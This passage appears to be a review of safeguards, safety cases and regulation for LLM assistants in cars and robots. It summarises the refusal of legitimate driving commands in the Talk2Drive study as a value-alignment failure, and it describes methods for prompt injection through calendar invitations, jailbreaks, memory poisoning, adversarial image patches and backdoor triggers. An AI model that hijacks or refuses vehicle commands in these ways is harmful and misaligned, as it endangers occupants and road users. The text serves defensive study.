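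Determining what caused a crash is harder than detecting it. The headlight failure was widely publicized, but the published accounts do not show what kind of model the assistant used. To confirm a prompt injection, an investigator would need the messages, the conversation and the tool calls from the minutes before the event, and the manufacturer may not have kept them. A company can also fix a flaw over the air without a recall, and the fix may leave no public record unless a rule requires the company to report the problem.

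The lack of attacks also does not show that the assistants would resist one. Nassi and colleagues note that many in the industry considered attacks on language models a low risk, partly because they had seen so few outside research. The researchers then hijacked three released Google products with calendar invitations and emails. A carmaker can test whether its assistant is any more resistant than those products without waiting for an incident.

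## Experiments on safeguards outside the model

A carmaker can limit the damage from a hijacked or mistaken model by putting safeguards around it. These safeguards can label the source of each input, clean camera images, restrict the tools available to the model, compare each action with the state of the car, and hand control to a simpler controller or the driver. Researchers have tested them on small robots, on recorded scenes and in simulations, but none of the experiments below used a production car.

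### Separating trusted from untrusted input

Ordinary software can label each piece of text as coming from the driver's microphone, the carmaker or a stranger's email. If it adds the label when the text arrives and stores it separately from the text, nothing written in the email can change it. The carmaker can then apply David C's rule and lower the assistant's privileges while it reads a stranger's message. The label identifies only the source, so it can't show that the content is true or that the driver isn't attempting a jailbreak.

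*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such labels and finds and repairs flaws in automotive software. Before each action, a guard checks that the action fits the task, relies only on inputs from authenticated sources and writes only to trusted destinations. A separate model can veto an action but cannot approve one that the fixed checks reject.

These rules would be too strict for a car assistant, because a driver who asks for directions to the address in a calendar invitation is deliberately relying on someone else's text. The published tests also have little bearing on vehicle commands, because they measured how many planted code flaws the system found (33 of 47, compared with 16 without the language model). Petrovic and colleagues say that the system never commits an unsafe action without approval, but they report no test of the guard and leave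 adaptive attackers for future work.

A simpler method is to warn the model that its input may be hostile. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, used such a warning on a small robot that relied on GPT-4o to find a red can in a room. The software also gave the model a record of its recent commands and checked each forward movement for obstacles. The attackers replaced 30% to 100% of the instructions with false ones. Some were openly harmful, such as an order to crash, and others subtly conflicted with the task, such as an order to turn away from the target.

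| Simulated robot, without → with the safeguards | Openly harmful instructions | Instructions that conflict with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the model recognised | 25% → 30% | 0% → 32% |
| Task score (0.50 with no attack) | 0.22 → 0.50 | 0.13 → 0.23 |
| Time per response | 5.6 s → 6.6 s | 5.6 s → 7.1 s |

Even with the warning, the model missed about 70% of the attacks. The task score, which gives full credit for a completed run and partial credit for an unfinished one, still returned to normal under the openly harmful instructions. The obstacle check or the record of commands may explain this recovery, but the published results compare only the full set of safeguards with none. On a physical robot, the safeguards raised the task score from 0.36 to 0.50 for one type of attack and from 0.25 to 0.32 for the other.

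The study's headline improvement of 325% means little because it averages relative changes, some from baselines close to zero. In one setting, recognition of attacks rose from 2% to 44%, which counts as a 2,100% gain even though the model still missed more than half of the attacks.

### Cleaning or flagging camera images

Software can also inspect each camera image before the model receives it. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that tries to reconstruct the image block by block. The network reconstructs ordinary scenes well but altered areas badly. If the errors cluster in one place, the software treats that area as a patch and covers it in grey. If they are spread across the image, the software adds a few computed words to the instructions to redirect the model's attention.

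The researchers tested this on Dolphins, the driving model that Robey and colleagues jailbroke, by asking it questions about recorded scenes. The scores below run from 0 to 100. For whole-image attacks, they combine accuracy, similarity of wording and a rating by another language model, while for patch attacks only the rating counts.

| Attack | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, NutVLM | Strongest attack, no defence | Strongest attack, NutVLM |
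|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes across the image | 45.0 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| Patch on a traffic sign | 55.6 | 56.1 | 50.9 | 53.6 |

NutVLM recovered more than half of the points lost to the strongest patches, but only about a fifth of those lost to the strongest whole-image attack. In the whole-image test it helped most when there was no attack, so part of the average gain does not come from defending against attacks. The advertised improvement of 4.89% is the sum of the average gains in the two tests, 1.06 and 3.83 points.

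Under the strongest whole-image attack, the score for questions about traffic lights fell from 59.0 without NutVLM to 54.8 with it, a loss that would matter on the road but is not visible in the average.

The detector correctly classified 72% of driving images as clean, patched or altered throughout. Peng and colleagues acknowledge some false detections, and a false detection of a patch could cover a real sign in grey. The detector might also miss a misleading sign in ordinary lettering, because the sign could reconstruct well and pass as clean.

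### Limiting which tools the model can call

The simplest way to stop a model from misusing a function is to withhold it. Lynk & Co did this for the headlights of moving cars after the crash in China.

Software can also check the details of each tool call. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a car assistant built with 25 such checks. One rejects a command for a window that isn't on the car's list of windows. Another rejects a destination code unless an earlier search returned it, so the model can't set an invented destination. Rules can also fix the order of actions, for example by requiring the car to authenticate the speaker before it unlocks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% compliance with ordering rules in tests of general software agents.

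*AgentSpec* (2025) tested how much protection such rules give and how much overhead they add. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a household robot is about to pour water. The rule checks the target against a list of things that are allowed to get wet, and stops the robot if the target is not on the list, such as a laptop.

Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. The rules reduced this to zero, but they also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, which made it easier to prevent every hazardous task.

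Tool limits offer little protection for a vision-language-action model, which calls no tools. They also can't stop other models from using a permitted tool at the wrong moment or with the wrong value.

### Checking each action against the state of the car

Suppose a passenger says "unlock all doors" while the car is travelling at 110 km/h. The model should refuse, but it makes a mistake and writes a call to the door-lock tool. The call is valid, since the tool exists and "all doors" is a permitted setting. Before it reaches the lock motors, the enforcement layer applies a fixed rule:

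allow an action only if it is within the limits set for the car's current state

A safeguard layer outside the model lets the car unlock its doors only at 5 km/h or less. The layer reads the speed from the wheel sensors and ignores anything the model has written about it. If the model tries to unlock the doors at 110 km/h, the layer blocks the call, and the assistant can tell the passenger that the doors will stay locked until the car stops.

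For this command, the model's error rate no longer matters. Afroze and colleagues call for this kind of independent check on vehicle state, and for another on permissions. Both are necessary, because a speed check alone would not block a command that a stranger shouts through the window of a parked car. The carmaker also has to decide what happens if the speed reading is missing. Blocking the command is the safer default while driving, provided people can still open the doors by hand after a crash.

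Now suppose the model sets a target speed of 40 km/h on a clear road where the limit is 80, because of a false stored memory like the one in Eslami and Yu's experiment. The enforcement layer applies the same rule, which for speed means that the target must not exceed the legal maximum, so it allows 40 km/h. The sensors and the rule have both worked correctly, but the car is now an obstacle to the lorry behind it.

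*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Most safety filters check for collisions and departures from the road, whereas this framework also checks whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its journey. For example, with 20 km to go, slowing from 80 to 40 km/h increases the remaining travel time from 15 to 30 minutes. The check would reject the lower speed if the driver had to arrive within 20 minutes, but not if the driver was in no hurry.

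#### Rules that a model writes for the scene

A fixed rule covers only situations that someone foresaw. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, an attempt to overcome this limit. RoboGuard uses a second language model to work out what general rules such as "do not harm anyone" mean in the robot's current surroundings. This model receives the rules and a map of nearby places and objects, but not the user's request, so a jailbreak can't reach it directly.

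The second model writes its conclusions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never go to region 1". Ordinary software then compares the robot's plan with these constraints step by step and replaces any plan that breaks one. The researchers tested RoboGuard on a simulated Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner and ran 210 trials of each attack.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
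|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether RoboGuard accepted each plan | – | 2.5% |
| Also given the map | – | 2.9% |
| Also given the constraints, but not the map | – | 3.8% |
| Given all of this | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard provides the strongest evidence for an external safeguard, because attackers who could adapt to it still mostly failed. However, they had only five rounds to improve each attack, and an attacker with more rounds might do better. On a physical Jackal robot, all 35 jailbreak attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

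The software provably enforces every constraint it receives. The remaining failures happened when the second model left out a constraint, for example because it didn't recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When this model answered without first reasoning in writing, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments. RoboGuard is outside the planner, but it still depends on a language model's judgement. It also needs an accurate map, so it gives little protection against an attacker who has deceived the robot's sensors.

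The results may not carry over to a car at speed. The robot moves between named places and can usually wait safely. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their logic may not suit systems whose safety depends on how they move. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a method for road vehicles. It verifies a language model's decision before the car carries it out, using reachability analysis, which calculates the positions that vehicles could reach in the next few seconds. Like any check of this kind, it requires the positions of the other vehicles.

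Rules written by a model also need human review. *AgentSpec* had a language model write traffic rules for Apollo, a conventional self-driving system. The rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One of the failed rules limited the speed in fog or rain to 30 km/h, but only in the fast lane. Another rule prevented a collision by making the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the hand-written version adjusted the following distance.

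#### The same idea in a car assistant

Bouchekir and colleagues' assistant also checks the state that an action would produce. One of the carmaker's rules is that switching on the air conditioning must close any window more than 20% open. If the driver's window is 25% open and the front passenger's is fully open, the software determines that both must close and sends the missing commands back to the model, which revises its draft.

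Claude Opus 4.8 used these checks on 30 unseen CAR-bench tasks, with no attacker present. It completed 16 tasks in all three attempts, compared with 15 for the organisers' baseline, and 24 tasks at least once, compared with the baseline's 20. The checks were most useful where code could look up a fact, such as whether a destination existed. They were least useful when a request was ambiguous, because code can verify that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

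The design suits a competition better than a safety system. If a check crashes, the software ignores the failure and continues. If a draft still breaks a rule after several revisions, the model revises it once more and the software releases the result without another check. For a door lock, the software should block the command in both cases.

### Falling back to a conventional controller or the driver

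When a check blocks a driving decision, the car needs a fallback. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as three parts: a capable controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because fully verifying realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible.

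The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Under firm braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 64 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If the monitor detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead, even a perfect fallback that can only brake will hit it.

The two controllers may also fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a fallback in a separate component isn't necessarily independent, because it may share sensors, power or processors with the main system. Simulations can hide this problem. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a monitor switches from a language-driven model to a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of all other road users from the simulator. A fallback in a real vehicle would have to rely on sensors, possibly the same ones an attacker had deceived.

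A monitor can detect a late answer more easily than a wrong one. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) simulated a language model that instructs a learner driver and can brake the car. If the model misses a deadline, fixed software takes control, for example by braking or pulling over. They timed each model 300 times and used its longest delay as the deadline. The deadlines were 186 milliseconds for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 250 for one with 8 billion and 613 for one with 70 billion.

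The smallest model was the fastest, but its instructions were so poor that the car failed to stop at a stop sign. Even if all its answers had met the deadline, the car might have been no safer.

Some answers missed the deadline even though the researchers had set it at the longest delay they measured. If delays vary at random, some misses are expected, because the next answer has about a one in 301 chance of being slower than all of the previous 300. At ten answers a second, as in this simulation, the fallback would trigger about every 30 seconds. Prahlad and colleagues also blame the extra load of running the rest of the system. A carmaker would need a longer deadline or a gentler response than emergency braking.

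The driver is the other possible fallback. The simulation assumes half a second between a driver's perception and response, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres. A driver who has been listening to a summary of their emails may need longer to understand the situation, and a driverless car has nobody who can take over.

### Attackers who adapt, blocked requests and delay

A safeguard can look effective because the attackers didn't know about it, and attackers could adapt in only one of these studies. It can also look effective because it blocks harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A slow safeguard can make the right decision too late.

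| Study | Could attackers adapt to the safeguard? | Effect on legitimate requests | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Blocked requests not counted | 1.0 to 1.6 s in simulation, 0.06 s on the physical robot |
| Peng and colleagues | No, fixed set of altered images | Average scores on clean images rose slightly | About 0.1 s per frame for the corrected instructions |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Yes, with up to full access | All ten safe tasks still worked | Not given in seconds; one extra model call |
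| *AgentSpec*, household robot | No | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | A few milliseconds |
| Bouchekir and colleagues | No attacker | Blocked requests not counted | 16 s per turn |

RoboGuard's perfect result on legitimate requests is weaker than it looks, because the safe tasks included counting chairs and inspecting a plant, which no sensible rule would forbid. A harder test would use requests close to the limit of what the rules allow, such as driving slowly past a person to reach a parking space. The loss of safe tasks in *AgentSpec* is probably a more realistic guide to how much rules interfere with legitimate tasks.

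Fixed rules take little time to check, and most of the delay comes from calling language models. *AgentSpec* evaluated a condition for the robot in about one millisecond, during which a car at 100 km/h moves three centimetres. The assistant by Bouchekir and colleagues took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, because the model had to revise its drafts and a second model reviewed uncertain cases. NutVLM adds little delay, but even without it, Dolphins processed less than one frame every two seconds, far too slow for driving.

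### Hardening the model or limiting its authority

Researchers disagree more about how much to rely on external checks than about whether to use them. One option is to harden the model by training or instructing it to resist attacks and make better decisions. The other is to limit what the model can do, on the assumption that it will sometimes fail.

The case for hardening is that many dangerous mistakes can't be caught by a simple rule. For example, a speed limit can't detect that a low target speed came from a false memory, nor can a list of tools resolve an ambiguous request. Tests by Afroze and colleagues showed that better models make fewer mistakes. HUDSON, the agent by Song and colleagues that looks for contradictions in traffic data, caught falsified objects that a limit on tools would have missed. Even RoboGuard worked much better when its checking model reasoned in writing.

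The argument for limiting a language model's authority is that even stronger models fail, and an attacker can search for the failures. RoboGuard left the planner unchanged and reduced unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attackers had full access. A fixed rule that ties door locks to wheel speed does better still, because a prompt can't change the wheel speed. Afroze and colleagues, whose results are among the best evidence for stronger models, also conclude that a language model should not make the final decision. However, limiting an assistant's authority makes it less useful, and one that can't operate anything is safe but has little value to the driver.

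The choice between a safeguard outside the model and the model's own judgement should depend on whether engineers can define the danger using something the car measures reliably. They usually can for doors, headlights and windows, so there is little reason to trust the model's judgement there. When they can't, as is often the case with a suspicious road sign or an oddly low speed, a carmaker needs both a better model and limits on how much harm a wrong decision can do.

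None of these studies compares stronger models and external checks on the same vehicle. The stronger models in the test by Afroze and colleagues made about a tenth as many false executes as Llama 3.1 8B, and RoboGuard cut the number of unsafe plans to about a fortieth. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first test measured ordinary mistakes and the second measured jailbreaks. A carmaker could make a fair comparison by running the same attacks and legitimate requests on an older and a newer model, each with and without the external checks.

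## What a safety case and the rules require

A carmaker has to show that its car is safe enough to sell, whether it relies on a stronger model, fixed rules or both. One established way to do so is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a top claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim "the doors stay locked while the car is moving" could rest on tests of the rule in the enforcement layer and on evidence that the speed sensor is reliable. If either is missing, a reviewer can see which part of the argument fails.

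### A safety case for steering by voice

Feakins and colleagues built part of a safety case for Talk2Drive, the research system that turns spoken requests into driving scripts. Their top claim is that the LLM-controlled feature is acceptably safe in a particular vehicle and a defined area of use. To support it, they examine one hazardous event, steering too late, and two possible causes.

The first cause is poor value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, uses "value alignment" for behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". A model that refuses a legitimate driving command is poorly aligned in this sense. The second cause is delay in the software.

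| Claim | What the Talk2Drive tests provide | Evidence that would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker has selected a suitable model | A comparison of four models on 30 commands | Selection criteria for the steering task, fixed before the test |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning have made its errors rare enough | Repeated errors in the choice of script, and no fine-tuning | Error rates on a large set of commands with agreed correct answers, before and after fine-tuning |
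| A safety monitor catches the remaining errors | No monitor | A working monitor, with its missed errors and false alarms |
| Commands take effect in time | Average delays of 1.8 seconds or more | A deadline for each manoeuvre, worst-case delays on the car's own equipment, and a safe response to a missed deadline |

Feakins and colleagues regard both branches as incomplete. They say that the approach to model selection is relatively untested and that it is unclear how a monitor would work. Their evidence for the first branch is also indirect, because a model refused a command to stop rather than one to steer.

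Part of the missing monitor would be easy to build. When the model refuses, it returns a sentence instead of the script name the software expects, so ordinary code could detect the refusal at once and tell the driver to steer by hand. A valid but wrong script, such as a lane change to the left when the driver asked for the right, is much harder to detect. The car could ask the driver to confirm the direction first, but this would add to the delay and make the second branch harder to complete.

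A faster language model alone would not complete the second branch. Transcribing the speech took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 to 45 metres. The carmaker also has to show that late answers are rare. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 misses the deadline, it needs about 30,000 independent trials without a miss. Thirty such trials would only rule out a miss rate above roughly 10%.

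The carmaker could instead use fixed software to discard any answer that arrives after the deadline. The safety case would then have to show that the car stays safe when it ignores a request, which is much easier to show if a driver is holding the wheel.

### The missing claim about attackers

Feakins and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work. A complete case would need a further claim: that nobody can cause dangerous steering by controlling what the model hears, reads or remembers. It could rest on four narrower claims:

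- **The carmaker knows every route by which outside content reaches the model.** The evidence would be a threat analysis that engineers have compared with the actual software.
- **A stranger's text cannot trigger steering.** Tests would have to show that the steering tool is unavailable while the model handles a message or web page. Eslami and Yu also recommend dividing the work so that no single agent interprets the request, plans the manoeuvre and checks its safety.
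- **The safeguards withstand attackers who know about them.** This requires attacks on the complete car, including its speech recognition and tools, with a stated number of attempts.
- **The carmaker can detect and correct a successful attack.** It would need records of inputs and tool calls, and an update process that it has tested.

Attackers can also undermine the other two branches. Ordinary commands caused the delays in the Talk2Drive tests, but an attacker may be able to slow a model's answers, as the backdoor triggered by reflections did. Feakins and colleagues switched off the system's memory for their tests, so their results don't cover false entries stored there.

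### Separating the target from the route

The first of these claims depends on a good threat analysis. ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity, separates the assets that need protection, the threats to them and the attack paths someone could use to carry out those threats. Stappen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*, argue that common lists of AI threats mix the three up. They examined ten categories from OWASP, a software security organisation, and classified seven as methods of attack, two as consequences and one as both.

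"Memory poisoning", for example, is a method that an attacker could use to obtain the driver's location, frighten the driver or bias the assistant's recommendations. An engineer who works only from the method's name could easily miss one of these harms.

Stappen and colleagues therefore start with the possible victims: the people in the car, the contacts an attacker could reach through the driver's accounts, other road users, and the companies providing the system. For the people in the car, they list seven kinds of asset: physical health, mental well-being, privacy, knowledge and beliefs, money, reputation, and relationships.

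This approach reveals dangers that a list of vehicle functions would miss. An assistant that can only talk could still cause a crash by distracting the driver with constant questions on a motorway. Stappen and colleagues cite research in which drivers' attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 750 metres.

To describe the routes, they draw a network of actors, such as the driver and the assistant, and data sources, such as a calendar. A poison path carries harmful content to the victim. A trigger path makes the assistant take in that content. The calendar attack on Gemini by Nassi and colleagues can be broken down in this way:

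| Part of the analysis | Calendar attack |
|---|---|
| Asset | The privacy of the user's meetings |
| Poison path | Attacker → invitation → calendar → assistant |
| Trigger path | User asks about upcoming events → assistant reads the calendar |

The breakdown also helps engineers choose a defence. Blocking the trigger path would defeat the assistant's purpose, because people want it to read their calendars. Hiding invitations from unknown senders would interrupt the poison path with much less loss of function.

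The same analysis applies when a car's assistant exchanges messages with another company's agent, for example to book a restaurant table. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for these messages, can verify which agent sent a message but leaves the receiving agent to check the content. If an attacker has compromised the restaurant's agent, its messages still pass the identity check. The protocol also doesn't mark whether an instruction came from a person or a machine.

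Stappen and colleagues published a tool that searches a system diagram for attack paths. It treats every link as equally easy to exploit, so it can find possible routes but can't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. They have not yet validated the method on production systems. The paper describes how the tool handles assistants that check for new email automatically, but later lists them as a case the tool excludes. A carmaker would need to resolve this inconsistency, because an attack on such an assistant may not require the driver to ask for anything.

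### Standards and UN regulations

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale.

| Instrument | What it requires | Whether it reaches an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence that AI in a vehicle is safe, from development to use | Yes, but with little on value alignment |
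| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards that occur without a fault, when a system works as designed but handles a situation badly | Yes, for misunderstood commands and late answers, but not for deliberate attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis and security work throughout the vehicle's life | Yes, as part of the vehicle, but without tests specific to LLMs |
| UN Regulation 155 | A cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for each vehicle type | Yes in principle, although its list of example threats predates LLM assistants |
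| UN Regulation 156 | A management system for software updates, with protection against tampering | Yes for a model stored in the car; less clearly for one on a supplier's server |
| UN Regulation 185 | A safety case, a safety management system and monitoring in use for automated driving | Yes if the model is part of the system that drives; no for an ordinary voice assistant |

According to Feakins and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five methods for value alignment. A carmaker can use four of them: adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework and written instructions for the model. The fifth, reward modelling, trains the model on judgements about its answers, and usually only the upstream laboratory has the access and resources to do it.

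Regulation 156 matters because a safety case applies to one version of the model. When a carmaker sends a new model to its cars, it is clearly updating their software. If a supplier replaces a model on its own server, the assistant's behaviour can change while the software in the car stays the same. The carmaker's test results would then be for a model that its customers no longer use. A contract that fixes the version, or gives the carmaker time to test a new one, would reduce this problem.

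Regulation 185 comes closest to requiring the kind of argument that Feakins and colleagues began. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). Many published attacks on driving models would need similar support for their test environments before they could serve as evidence about a real car.

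The January draft required an automated system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft applied to systems that perform the whole driving task while active. XPeng's model assists a driver who remains in charge, so it would come under the separate UN rules for driver assistance.

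### EU law after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. These requirements do not apply directly to cars, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the main motor vehicle regulations in Section B, which gets the lighter treatment of the Act's two groups of existing product laws.

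The Digital Omnibus, an amendment published in July 2026, kept this arrangement. Under its official text on EUR-Lex, only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes, can also apply once the vehicle laws include the Act's high-risk requirements.

Those requirements can therefore reach cars only through vehicle law. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain technical rules on AI safety components under the vehicle safety regulation, and the European Commission's *Article 107* requires the same for certain rules under the type-approval regulation. This duty is weaker than a duty to adopt the requirements, and neither article sets a deadline. For machinery, which the Omnibus moved into Section B, the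 Commission must add the relevant requirements by 2 August 2028. High-risk rules on AI in other regulated products now start on the same date, but that date has little direct effect on cars.

The Omnibus also clarifies which systems count as safety components. An AI system used solely for convenience or other non-safety assistance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that only chooses music would not qualify, but one that could switch off the headlights at night, as in the crash in China, probably would, even if the manufacturer sold it as a convenience. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), installing AI in a regulated product does not by itself give the AI a safety function.

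Because of the exemption, carmakers that buy closed models cannot rely on Article 25 of the amended Act, which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its AI suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. Such an agreement could help a carmaker test a supplier's model. Laboratories have a separate duty to give documentation to companies that build on their general-purpose models, but documents are a poor substitute for testing, and a carmaker that wants more access has to negotiate it.

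Article 60a could help produce better evidence. It lets EU countries allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in vehicles, under a plan the manufacturer agrees with the authorities. The tests are meant to check the systems against the Act's high-risk requirements, even though they do not yet apply to the finished car.

### China and the United States

China has mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495-2024) and software updates (GB 44496-2024). They have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and cover much the same topics as UN Regulations 155 and 156. Neither Chinese standard contains a test specific to language models. China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services can also apply to a car's assistant, but they mainly concern the content it produces, so they offer little protection against a wrong vehicle command.

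The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and they must recall cars with safety defects, including software defects. An LLM that made a car unsafe could therefore lead to a recall, as the conventional software flaw in the Jeep Cherokee did in 2015. But recalls usually happen after someone has found the problem. The federal road safety agency's 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 restricts connectivity and automated-driving software with links to China or Russia from model year 2027, but it concerns the supplier and doesn't address how well a model resists attack.

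The UN has also developed a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving, which parallels Regulation 185. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each participating country must implement it through its own regulatory process. A UN vote therefore does not by itself oblige an American manufacturer to write a safety case.

### Whether existing standards are enough

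One view is that existing standards are adequate if companies apply them well. They require a carmaker to identify and control hazards, whatever technology causes them. For example, a thorough hazard analysis should have caught the voice assistant's ability to switch off the headlights at speed, whether or not the assistant used an LLM.

Security researchers have also extended the existing methods, as Nassi and colleagues did when they adapted ISO/SAE 21434 to rank their attacks on Gemini. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes software checks aligned with ISO/SAE 21434 and with ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults. One check looks for code that would make a car accelerate after detecting a pedestrian. This is a weaker example of extending these methods, because the language model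 helps engineers analyse software during development and does not operate the car.

Others argue that the standards rest on assumptions that LLMs do not meet. According to Eslami and Yu, the standards assume that components behave predictably, and do not cover failures that arise from an agent's memory, goals or reasoning. Stappen and colleagues make a similar criticism of the threat analysis, although they keep its basic structure. Feakins and colleagues point out that a carmaker using a closed general-purpose model also lacks the development records that established assurance methods rely on.

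The scoring method used by Nassi and colleagues, for example, rates an attack's likelihood on six factors, none of which directly measures how often the model obeys the attacker. One factor is the information an attacker needs. An attack scores 3 if public information is enough, 2 if it requires the victim's email address, 1 if it requires a password and 0 if it requires knowledge of how the assistant works internally. If one assistant follows 60% of malicious invitations and another follows 1%, both get the same score as long as the attacks take the same skill, information and preparation, even though the second assistant is far safer.

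The criticism therefore applies most strongly to testing. The standards already give carmakers a sound way to find threats and assign responsibility, and a new standard that repeated this work for LLMs would add little. But a carmaker could follow the process carefully and still test its assistant against only a few old attacks. Approval authorities need to know how often attacks succeed against the complete vehicle, how many attempts the testers made, and whether the testers knew about the safeguards.

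Specifying the testers' access, time and number of attempts, and letting them choose the attacks, would be a better way to get this evidence than using a fixed list of attack phrases. Developers could train their models to resist a fixed list without making them much safer against other attacks. The carmaker should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.
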